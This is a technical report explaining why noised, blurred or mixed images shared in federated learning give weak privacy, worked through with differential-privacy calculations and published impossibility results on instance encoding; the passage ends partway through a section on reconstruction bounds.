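# Does sharing perturbed images in federated learning protect privacy?

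## Federated learning, shared images and the ways they can leak

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies, and a central server coordinates them. Each client trains the current model on its own records and sends the updated model to the server, which combines the updates from all the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, along with federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that most later systems build on. They worked at Google and had in mind the photos and typed text on people's phones.

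Federated learning does worse when the clients' data differ, and a common remedy is for clients to share some images as well. Many schemes first blur, shrink or mix the images or add noise to them, and their designers often say this protects the people shown.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose client k holds n_k images and the clients in a round hold n between them. A round then runs as follows.

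1. The server picks a random fraction C of all clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (weights) written w.
2. Each chosen client splits its images into batches of size B. For each batch b it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the error and η the step size.
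3. The client goes through all its images E times in this manner and returns its final weights, w_k.
4. The server averages the returned weights in proportion to the data behind them, w ← Σ (n_k / n) w_k, so a client with 300 images counts three times as much as a client with 100.

A client that makes five passes over 600 images with a batch size of 10 takes 300 training steps between messages. The design has clients do this much work locally because phones compute easily but communicate slowly.

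The photos themselves never leave the device. A model update cannot contain more information about the photos than the photos do, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But they pointed out that for a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed, and they noted that attacks on image models remain possible. Later researchers built such attacks, called gradient inversion, in which the attacker searches for images whose model update matches the one a client sent.

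### Why uneven data hurts, and why people share images

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's collection looks like a random sample of all clients' data. Real collections are usually non-IID. For example, one person may photograph dogs and another food, or one hospital may treat children and another veterans.

In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy FedAvg loses when clients hold different classes. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. When they split the photos at random among ten clients, FedAvg reached about 81% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 67% with two classes per client and 44% with one. A client that holds only cat photos trains its model towards labelling every image "cat", while the other nine train theirs towards their own classes, so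 averaging the ten models produces a poor one.

They measured the skew with the earth mover's distance, which here is the sum over classes of |p_k(i) − p(i)|, the gap between class i's share on the client and its share overall. For a client with only one class out of ten, this is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. They also proved an upper bound, which grows with this distance, on how far the federated weights can stray from those that pooled training would give. Accuracy fell unevenly as the distance grew, from 81% at 0 to 74% at 1.44, 54% at 1.764 and 44% at 1.8. Most of the loss occurred at the largest distances, so adding a small amount of data from other classes should recover much of it.

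The team set aside 10,000 photos and divided the other 40,000 among ten clients, giving each client a single class. From the reserved photos, they drew a common set with equal numbers of every class. Sharing a common set of 4,000 photos, a tenth of what the clients held together, raised accuracy from 44% to 74%. Sending each client a random half of that set, along with a model already trained on the set, worked about as well. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that 5% shared data adds 30 points. However, the 5% is a share of all the clients' data combined. Each client had 4,000 photos and received 2,000 more, so its data grew by half.

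The common set in that experiment came from outside the clients' own data, so Zhao and colleagues could call it "not privacy sensitive". Often no such outside set exists, for example for a rare disease, and the shared images have to come from the clients. There is still an incentive to share them. In a CIFAR-10 test in *FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), FedAvg's accuracy fell from 78.5% with one client to 39% with a hundred, partly because each client then had so little data.

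### What clients share

*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides what can be shared into models, synthetic data and "knowledge", meaning a network's outputs or internal activations. Schemes for images can be divided more finely. In some, a few clients share raw samples. In others, clients share perturbed copies, mixtures of several images, or small distilled sets that stand in for a large one. Others share features, which are representations computed from an image and sent in its place.

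The alterations are easiest to compare on a single CIFAR-10 photo, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The definitions of blurring, pixelization and cropping follow *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of obfuscation methods.

- Noise adds a random number to every value; with a standard deviation of 0.1, each of the 3,072 numbers is typically off by about a tenth of the full range.
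- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so that with a 5×5 window every new pixel blends 25 old ones.
- Pixelization cuts the photo into blocks and fills each with its average colour; an 8×8 grid leaves 64 coloured squares, or 192 distinct numbers.
- Pixelization with noise (DP-Pix) adds a random number to each of those 192 averages and may blur the result to make it look better.
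- Cropping blacks out a region; a 16×16 black square over a face deletes 768 of the numbers and leaves the other 2,304 exactly as they were.
- Shrinking sends a thumbnail, for instance 8×8 pixels, which also comes to 192 numbers.
- Mixing takes a weighted average of several photos and of their labels, such as 60% of a cat and 40% of a truck, with the label "0.6 cat, 0.4 truck".
- Dataset distillation optimises a few synthetic images until a model trained on them does almost as well as one trained on the originals; thousands of cat photos might become ten odd-looking 32×32 pictures.

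Blur keeps an image's information in a more diffuse form, as Mahloujifar and colleagues put it, while pixelization and shrinking discard some of it. Features can contain more data than the image. For example, a network layer that outputs 64 maps of 16×16 values turns the image's 3,072 numbers into 16,384.

### Who can see the shared material

The server usually sees the most. The standard assumption is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private facts from what it receives. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), for example, assumes a server that runs the training correctly and then tries to invert the clients' updates. A malicious server could also alter its messages to extract more, but most tests of shared images don't cover that case. The server also usually knows how the clients alter their images. In *FedPix*, by Zhao and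 colleagues, the server trains the program that shrinks the photos, so it knows every parameter. It also receives the labels in readable form, and in a clinic the label may be the diagnosis.

When images are shared for all clients to train on, every client can see them. In *FedFed* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each client adds noise to one part of every image, and the server pools the results into a dataset for all clients. A hospital in such a federation would hold data derived from other hospitals' patients. It would also hold thousands of similar images of its own, which would give it a good data prior (an attacker's knowledge of how such images look). Attackers today usually store that knowledge in a generative model.

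Outsiders may have only the finished model, or the shared images if someone publishes or steals them. They can still read the paper that describes how the images were altered. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact algorithm, its settings and the location of the altered region. They call this a worst case, but a fairly realistic one, because some data releases include the obfuscation code.

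Shared images are also harder to protect than updates. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so clients can hide each one with random masks that cancel in the sum, a technique called secure aggregation. Images that other clients will train on in the ordinary way have to arrive in readable form. They also stay in use throughout training, whereas the server can delete an update once it has applied it. Anyone who received a shared image can keep a copy and try again to recover the original years later with better tools.

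### Two kinds of attack

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to rebuild a private image from what the client shared. The attacker can search for the image by starting from a guess x and adjusting it to minimize ‖y − G(x)‖, the difference between the shared image y and the guess after the known alteration G. If many photos would produce the same y, the data prior helps to pick a plausible one. Alternatively, the attacker can take public images of the same kind, alter them as the clients did, and train a network to turn altered images back into originals.

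In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has an image and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership can reveal private information. For example, if a scan is in a cancer clinic's training set, the person scanned was probably a patient there. When clients share synthetic images, one simple method in the survey by Shao and colleagues is to measure the distance from the attacker's image to the nearest shared image and treat a small distance as a sign of membership. Researchers commonly test these attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

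An image that resists one attack does not necessarily resist the other. A mixture of two photos may be too muddled for anyone to separate, yet still be closer to those two photos than to any other picture.

### How to read the similarity scores

Papers on reconstruction mostly report three scores, each comparing the attacker's result with the original.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends only on the average squared error between corresponding values, MSE, and the largest possible value, MAX:

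PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

On a 0-to-1 scale, errors of about 0.1 give 20 decibels and errors of about 0.03 give 30. Ordinary lossy compression gives 30 to 50 decibels.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images and averages over the windows. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

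where the small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares images using a neural network. Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), after finding that a network's internal activations match human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM do. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation as feeding both images through the network and adding up the weighted squared differences between their activations at several layers, so identical images score zero.

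In a privacy test, high PSNR, high SSIM and low LPIPS all indicate weaker protection. In the *FedPix* experiments, CIFAR-10 photos that were only downsampled still scored about 23 decibels PSNR and 0.83 SSIM against the originals. All three scores require the original image, so a researcher can compute them but a real attacker cannot.

These scores are also rough guides to what a person would recognise. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, attacked 14 image classifiers, had five people judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable, and used those judgments to rank the classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared this ranking with each score's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. A tau of 0.29 means that SSIM and the human judges put a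 given pair of classifiers in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one of their examples, all three scores rated an unrecognisable reconstruction as closer to the original than a recognisable one.

### Why a low score is not a limit

Even if the similarity score measured leakage perfectly, a second problem would remain. Privacy depends on the most that any procedure could extract from the shared image, but an experiment tests only one or a few procedures, so its result is a lower bound. A high score therefore shows that the image leaks, while a low score shows only that the attempts tested failed, and they may have been weak.

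*Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) reports two attacks on a scheme in which clients share a network's activations. A search-based attack on noised activations produced pictures that did not visibly resemble the private ones. A learning-based attack on activations without noise recovered images at 29.8 decibels and 0.95 SSIM. Because the tests differed in both noise and attack method, they cannot show how much of the difference came from the noise. The unrecognisable pictures alone would have been poor evidence that the scheme is safe.

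Attack methods also improve, while the images already shared stay the same. Earlier gradient inversion attacks did much worse once clients added noise to their gradients, a common defence. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) then recovered better images from noised gradients with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise step by step (*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*).

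Sometimes no one has tried an attack. When Shao and colleagues compared sharing methods, they knew of no inversion attack that worked from shared data alone. For distilled and mixed images, they scored the shared images as if they were the attacker's reconstruction, and they entered membership inference as random guessing. Those entries reflect a gap in the research at the time, but a reader could easily mistake them for measured resistance to attack.

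Only a proof that covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, can set an upper limit on leakage. The best-known guarantee of this type is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of any output. Adding noise can provide this guarantee in principle, but *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* warns that enough noise to guarantee privacy would leave the model effectively useless.

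## What a formal guarantee requires, and why added noise is not one by itself

Differential privacy, defined by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006, is a property of the procedure that produces an output, so nobody can tell by looking at a noised photo whether the procedure that made it was differentially private. That depends on how likely the procedure was to produce the same output from somebody else's photo.

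### The definition

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and uses random numbers to produce an output. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from M's random numbers. When δ = 0, ε = 0.1 means that changing one record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. For ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and for ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

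The term δ allows for rare failures, and a failure can expose a person's data completely. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a procedure that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's data unchanged. A hospital that did this with 10,000 photos would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. People therefore set δ far below one over the number of records, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

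In this form the definition protects one record among many, and it relies on a trusted party who holds them all. A client that shares individual images has no such crowd to hide each one in. The version that fits this case is local differential privacy, in which each data holder randomises its own record before sending it. The inequality then has to hold for any two images x and x′ that the client might have held:

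P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The local form is much more demanding, because a photo of one patient must produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as a photo of any other patient or of something unrelated, such as a truck. Near and Darais note that it gives less accurate results for the same ε, since every participant adds the full amount of noise, and that people rarely use it for anything as complex as machine learning.

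### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

To turn noise into a guarantee, one first has to know how much there is to hide. Suppose the client wants to release f(D), a list of numbers computed from its data. The sensitivity of f is the largest distance between its values on two neighbours,

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The textbook rule for choosing σ is

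σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

This rule holds only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived a condition that is exact for every ε. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Δ and σ appear only as a ratio, so a noise level means nothing for privacy until someone states the sensitivity.

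A paper that reports only that clients added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives σ but no bound on Δ. It also doesn't define what counts as one record, which determines the neighbours and therefore Δ. Readers can't tell from σ how many times the clients released something about the same photo, or whether the protection would survive a better attack than the ones tested. A paper that reports only that clients blurred the images leaves out all of this and σ as well.

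### Telling two candidate photos apart

The inequality can be read equivalently as a limit on how well an attacker can do in a guessing game. The attacker sees the output and has to decide which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. The more often even the best possible test gives the wrong answer, the more private the procedure is. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) bases its whole treatment on this reading.

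Suppose a client shares a noised copy y of either photo x₀ or photo x₁, each equally likely, and the attacker has clean copies of both. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the best test compares how probable y is under each candidate. For normal noise this amounts to picking the candidate closer to y. Let d be the distance between the two photos and suppose the true one is x₀. Only the part of the noise that points along the line from x₀ to x₁ can mislead the attacker, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The attacker picks the wrong photo when it exceeds half the distance, so

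probability of error = Φ(−d/2σ).

If d is small compared with σ, the error is close to the 50% expected from pure guessing. If d is ten times σ, the error is about 3 in 10 million.

The formula also explains why noise that looks heavy can protect so little. If two photos of n values each differ by r per value on average, they lie r√n apart, while the noise along the line between them stays at σ however large n is. The noise looks heavy because the eye judges each pixel separately, but a test that combines thousands of values can still tell the photos apart.

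In membership inference, a false alarm and a missed member may not matter equally. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives the full trade-off for Gaussian noise from the same lemma: if the attacker tolerates a false-alarm rate of α, the miss rate is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Δ/σ). Dong and colleagues use the ratio μ = Δ/σ itself as a privacy measure, called Gaussian differential privacy.

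A real attacker seldom has clean copies of exactly two candidates, and *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) notes that limits computed for such a well-informed attacker usually overestimate the danger in practice. The paper also finds that limits for an attacker with no knowledge of images underestimate it, since a diffusion model can supply that knowledge and clean up a noised picture. A guarantee against every attacker still has to cover the best-informed one, and in membership inference the attacker does hold the candidate.

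### A noised photo, worked through

The numbers that follow are this report's own calculations from these formulas. Suppose normal noise of variance 0.15 is added to a CIFAR-10 photo, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. This noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 0.39, more than a third of the full range. The noised copy has a PSNR of about 8 decibels against the original. A plain grey square would be closer to the original, at about 12 decibels, if the photo's values had a standard deviation of 0.25 around that grey.

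Two photos that differ by 0.25 per value (root mean square) are 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9 apart, so d/2σ is about 17.9. Given a noised copy of one of them, the best test for which of the two was noised picks the wrong photo with a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹, even though the copy resembles the original less than a grey square does.

For the formal guarantee, the sensitivity is the largest distance between any two images. A black image and a white one differ by 1 in each of their 3,072 values, so Δ = √3,072 ≈ 55. The exact condition gives ε ≈ 10,800 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The textbook rule does not apply to ε above 1, and using it here would give about 690, which is too low by a factor of almost 16.

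| Standard deviation of the noise (pixel range 1) | Chance that the best test picks the wrong one of the two photos | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 156,000 |
| 0.39 (variance 0.15) | about 10⁻⁷¹ | about 10,800 |
| 1 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 1,770 |
| 5 | 8% | about 108 |
| 33 | 42% | 8 |
| 207 | 49% | 1 |

At ε = 8, already a loose guarantee, the noise is 33 times as large as the range from black to white. A classifier would need a very large number of such images to learn anything from them.

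Clients may never share all-black or all-white pictures, so a scheme could promise protection only between images no farther apart than the two photos above. Δ would then fall to 13.9, but ε would still be about 790, mainly because the photos differ in thousands of values at once.

Releasing an average requires much less noise. If a hospital releases the average of 1,000 such photos, replacing one photo changes each value by at most 0.001, so the sensitivity falls from 55 to 0.055. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.033 is then enough for ε = 8, and the average remains usable. DP-SGD, which trains models by adding noise to clipped gradients, benefits from the same effect, which is lost when images are shared one by one.

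### What counts as one record

The same noise gives a very different ε depending on the unit of privacy. If the protected record is a single pixel, two neighbouring images differ in only three colour values and Δ is √3. Noise of variance 0.15 then gives ε ≈ 28, compared with 10,800 when the record is the whole image. The smaller figure means only that an attacker who already knows the rest of the photo will have some trouble working out the colour of one pixel, which does not meaningfully protect the person in it.

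Pixelization with noise is a published example. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) describes the original scheme for greyscale images with values from 0 to 255. The scheme averages each b × b block of pixels and adds Laplace noise with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. Two images count as neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels. Changing m pixels can move the block averages by at most 255m/b² in total, which is the sensitivity. When b and m are both 16, the sensitivity is about 16, so ε = 0.5 requires noise with a scale of about 32.

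This is a formal guarantee with ε = 0.5, but it covers changes to at most 16 pixels. A face that fills 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, or 256 groups of 16. Each group adds 0.5, so the guarantee for the whole face weakens to ε = 128. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) notes the same linear loss for Gaussian differential privacy. An attacker may still fail to recognise the face, perhaps because the block averages discard detail, but not because of the ε of 0.5.

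The unit can also be too small when one person contributes several images. If a patient has ten scans in the shared set, a guarantee for each scan protects the patient less than it protects a single scan, because every scan can leak information about them. Near and Darais consider the unit more important to real privacy, in many ways, than the value of ε, and recommend protecting everything that one person contributes as the default. They acknowledge that for pictures the unit can be hard or even impossible to define, because it is often unclear whose data a picture is, as with a group photo.

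### Releasing the same photo again

Privacy losses add up across releases about the same data. In the simplest form of this rule, known as composition, an (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private release and an (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private release are together (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. This matters in federated training because it runs for many rounds, and a client that adds fresh noise to the same photos in every round gives the server new information about them each time.

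The server's simplest attack is to average the copies it receives. Suppose it collects 25 copies of one photo, each with independent noise of variance 0.15. Averaging leaves the photo intact, since it is the same in every copy, and cuts the noise variance to 0.15/25 = 0.006. PSNR rises from 10 · log₁₀(1/0.15) ≈ 8 decibels to 10 · log₁₀(1/0.006) ≈ 22, close to the PSNR of the CIFAR-10 photos that were only downsampled in *FedPix*. The server needs no generative model or other knowledge of what photos look like.

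With Gaussian noise, the average of 25 noisy copies retains everything the copies reveal about the photo, so releasing all 25 is equivalent to releasing one copy with a fifth of the noise. If the noise is large enough for ε = 8 per copy at δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition gives ε ≈ 69 for all 25 at the same δ, which is still far above 8. Adding up the parameters of each copy overstates the loss, giving ε = 200 and δ = 25 × 10⁻⁵. Dong and colleagues developed their version of differential privacy largely because ε and δ cannot track such accumulation exactly.

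A client can avoid the problem by drawing the noise once, sending the same noised copy every time, and releasing nothing else computed from the clean photo. Some schemes cannot do this because the alteration changes during training. In *FedPix*, the server keeps updating the program that shrinks the photos, and the clients then upload new versions. Zhao and colleagues state that their protocol puts no formal bound on the cumulative leakage from these uploads, and that they aim for resistance in experiments, not a guarantee.

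### Why blur can never qualify

Blur, pixelization, shrinking and cropping involve no random numbers, so the same photo always produces the same result. Call such an alteration G, and take two photos x and x′ for which G(x) and G(x′) differ. Let E contain the single output G(x). The probability of E is 1 if the client held x, and 0 if it held x′. The definition then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which forces δ to be 1 whatever ε is, and with δ = 1 every procedure satisfies the definition, including publishing the raw photo. The only deterministic alteration that passes is one that turns every photo into the same picture, and nobody could train on that. Making the blur stronger changes nothing in this argument, as long as two photos somewhere still give different results.

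The corresponding attack is easy to carry out. Someone who has a patient's photo and knows how the clinic blurs images can blur the photo in the same way and look for an exact match in the shared data. This works even if a human viewer couldn't recognise anyone in the blurred images.

A formal guarantee requires randomness, but randomness alone is not enough. Suppose the client picks one of ten blur widths at random. A photo then has ten possible results, and the attacker can compute all ten. Unless another photo could produce one of the same ten, the test still never fails. Bounded noise has the same weakness. If the client adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each value, two photos that differ by more than 0.2 in even one value have no possible output in common. A proof of the guarantee must show that, for every pair of photos, each output one photo can produce is also a plausible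 output of the other. Normal noise can meet this requirement in principle because it can take any value, however improbable, but the calculation above shows how much of it an image needs.

### Why a real guarantee survives later attacks

Let A be anything an attacker might do to the output, such as sharpening it, running it through a generative model or comparing it with a billion photos from the web. For any set E of final results, let A⁻¹(E) be the set of outputs that A turns into a member of E. Then

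P[A(M(x)) ∈ E] = P[M(x) ∈ A⁻¹(E)] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ A⁻¹(E)] + δ = e^ε · P[A(M(x′)) ∈ E] + δ.

The result of the attack therefore satisfies the same inequality as the output it started from, even if the attack uses random numbers of its own. Because of this property, called post-processing, a guarantee proved today also covers attacks invented later. It is also why Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, can write that the guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's background knowledge or computing power.

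Honest users also benefit from the property. Balle and Wang recommend routinely denoising the output of the Gaussian mechanism, since this can greatly improve accuracy without weakening privacy. Likewise, a client may clip a noised photo's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and save it as an ordinary image file.

The success of modern denoisers on noised photos is consistent with post-processing. If a denoiser recovers a person's face from a photo with noise of variance 0.15, the guarantee was already weak before denoising, with ε at about 10,800. With a noise standard deviation of 33, a generative model may still return a sharp, convincing face, but that face will depend almost entirely on the model's training data rather than on the person in the photo.

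Near and Darais stress that differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that someone could make without that person's data. This limit matters for medical images. If a model trained on other patients learns to detect a disease from a scan, anyone with the model and a patient's scan can use it to look for the disease, even if that patient took no part in the training.

### Judging a claimed guarantee

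NIST published the final version of the guidelines as Special Publication 800-226 in March 2025. According to NIST, the revisions mainly made the draft's language more precise. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. ε is at the top, resting on the unit of privacy. The algorithm's correctness and usefulness come next, and the base covers questions such as whom the system trusts, who has access and how exposed the raw data are. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if the party holding the raw data is untrustworthy.

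Near and Darais report a consensus that ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many deployed systems have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments suggest that the upper end of that range does not always protect people in practice. The ε for a noised photo reaches the thousands, far above any of these values.

They suggest checking the unit by writing down two situations that an attacker would want to tell apart, then asking whether they are neighbours under the stated definition. For shared images, the two situations might be "this client's data include a photo of Anna" and "this client's data do not include a photo of Anna". If the unit is 16 pixels, these situations are not neighbours, so the guarantee does not directly address whether the client's data include Anna's photo.

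Two values of ε are comparable only if their units and δs match. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a realistic procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than another with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a procedure look less private than it is. For one DP-SGD training run, the full trade-off curve shows that a membership attack with 10% false alarms can detect at most 61% of members. With only ε and δ, the best available bound is 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ instead, which describes DP-SGD almost perfectly. This is a reason to ask for the full accounting before dismissing a moderately large ε. It doesn't make the noised photo more private, because the two-candidate test gives the attacker's error there directly, not through a loose bound.

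The guidelines also warn that a differentially private release does not protect other releases from the same data. In federated learning, a client may send noised images together with ordinary model updates, and the noise on the images does not limit what the updates reveal. It also does not protect labels the client sends in readable form.

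## What has been proved about hiding images that stay useful for training

Hiding a single photo with noise at ε = 8 takes noise 33 times as large as the range from black to white. Other alterations might do better, but Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, proved limits that apply to all of them, including any not yet invented. They define instance encoding as transforming the training examples once and then training an ordinary model on the transformed copies, so the term covers blurring, noising, mixing and passing photos through a neural network.

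In their setting, an encoder turns a labelled dataset into an encoded one, and a standard learning algorithm trains on the result. The attacker sees the encoded data and can run the encoder, but does not have the original dataset. They measure privacy with a guessing game. The attacker names two photos, x₀ and x₁, that have the same label, so the label cannot reveal the answer. A referee secretly picks one of them, adds it to a set of other photos, encodes the whole set and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which photo was added. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a right answer minus one half, so random guessing has an advantage of zero.

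### Telling two datasets apart

The most general theorem applies to any encoder, including one that processes all n photos together. It assumes that the scheme produces models with at least 51% accuracy on ordinary photos for more than one way of labelling them. If one labelling were enough, the encoder could ignore the data and output a fixed classifier.

Suppose one labelling rule is "shows an animal" and another is "taken outdoors", and each is true of half of all photos. Carlini and colleagues prove that some attacker must then have an advantage of order 1/n.

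1. Take one dataset in which animals carry the label 1, and another in which they carry the label 0. The attacker trains a model on the encoded data and tries it on enough photos with known content. If the model tends to label animals 1, the encoding came from the first dataset. This test almost never fails, because the models are better than chance.
2. The two datasets have opposite labels, which the rules of the game forbid, so the attacker connects them through two intermediate ones. Dataset A contains outdoor animals labelled 1 and indoor scenes without animals labelled 0. Dataset B contains outdoor scenes without animals labelled 1 and indoor animals labelled 0. Each dataset now shares a labelling rule with the next one along the path. The test gives different answers at the two ends, so on at least one of the three legs its behaviour must change by a third of the total.
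3. On that leg, the attacker replaces the photos of one dataset with photos from the other, one at a time. The change is spread over n replacements, so at least one replacement accounts for 1/n of it or more. The datasets just before and just after that replacement differ in a single photo.

For 1,000 photos, the guaranteed advantage is a few hundredths of a percentage point. It could hardly be much larger in general, because an encoder that sees all the photos could train a differentially private model and publish only that model. The theorem therefore rules out perfect hiding of the kind encryption gives, but allows a small ε on a large dataset.

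Cryptographers can also require that the server learn nothing beyond the final model. Carlini and colleagues point out that no scheme in which clients send their encoded data once can achieve this for a non-trivial task, because the server can combine one client's encoded photos with photos it made up, train another model, and repeat this as often as it likes.

### Telling two images apart

A much stronger result holds, under two further assumptions, when the encoder handles images and labels separately, as most image-sharing schemes do. First, models trained on encoded photos must label encoded photos with an error rate of at most r. Second, the same encoder must work for a collection of labelling rules varied enough that, for any fixed list of answers, a random photo's answers nearly always differ from the list on at least a fraction t of the rules. For t = 0.4, 200 independent rules are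 enough if each is true of half the photos.

The attacker labels their own photos by each rule in turn, encodes them and trains one classifier per rule. Given an encoded photo that came from either x₀ or x₁, the attacker runs all the classifiers and compares their answers with the true answers for x₀. On average, a share r of the answers will differ if the photo came from x₀, and about half will differ if it came from x₁. The attacker guesses x₀ whenever the share that differs is below t.

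By Markov's inequality, the attacker recognises x₀ with probability at least 1 − r/t, and mistakes x₁ for x₀ at most 1% of the time. With t = 0.4, the guaranteed probability of recognising x₀ is 95% when the classifiers' error rate r is 2%, but only 25% when r is 30%. "Almost surely distinguishable" is therefore a fair summary only for encodings that stay very useful.

Both assumptions can fail even when the images remain useful for training. A model might learn from a million heavily noised photos to label clean ones well, yet be close to chance on any one noised photo. Then r would be near one half and the theorem would guarantee nothing. An encoder built for a single task also need not preserve the answers to 200 questions. In the extreme, it could replace each photo with its correct label, which would hide everything else and allow perfect training, but only someone who already had a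 perfect classifier could build it.

Carlini and colleagues prove a similar result for any single task. Either an attacker can tell some pairs of encoded photos apart, or one can extract an almost perfect classifier from the scheme by encoding a photo many times and taking a majority vote of the model's answers. If the vote is often wrong, the model labels encodings of some photos no better than chance and encodings of others reliably, which lets an attacker tell them apart. So if no known method comes close to perfect accuracy on a task, useful encodings for that task must leak information about the photos.

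### From telling apart to rebuilding

An attacker who can tell two encoded photos apart may still be unable to reconstruct either one. For example, an encoding that reliably leaks whether a photo was taken outdoors lets an attacker distinguish many pairs but reveals little else. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out encodings that prevent reconstruction. They reconstructed photos from InstaHide, a published image-mixing scheme, but with an attack designed for that scheme.

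Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, take the impossibility results as a reason to give up on indistinguishability for encoded images and limit reconstruction instead. Several such limits now exist. Each depends on an assumption about the attacker's prior knowledge of the data, because someone who already knows the photo can "reconstruct" it without using the encoded image.

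### Limits on the chance of a close reconstruction

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proposed a definition called reconstruction robustness. Let Z be a photo drawn at random from the attacker's prior, M(Z) what the attacker sees, and ℓ a measure of error. The procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction-robust if every attack R satisfies

P[ℓ(Z, R(M(Z))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

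Under this definition, no attack gets within error η of the photo Z with probability above γ. The definition was written for trained models and assumes an attacker who knows every training record except Z, but it works for any randomised release.

Let κ be the baseline chance of success for an attacker who ignores the release and always submits the same best guess. Balle and colleagues proved that if M is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then γ is at most κ · e^ε. They note that earlier work gave the same bound for local differential privacy, the form that applies to photos shared one by one.

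If the attacker has narrowed the photo down to 256 equally likely candidates, κ is 1/256. At ε = 1, the attacker picks the right one at most about 1% of the time, but at ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. With a million candidates, ε = 8 still limits the attacker to 0.3%. The less the attacker knows, the larger ε can be while still protecting the photo. If they know only that the photo is some point in a d-dimensional ball, success is exponentially unlikely as long as ε grows more slowly than d. For a CIFAR-10 photo d is 3,072, which might suggest that an ε in the hundreds is harmless.

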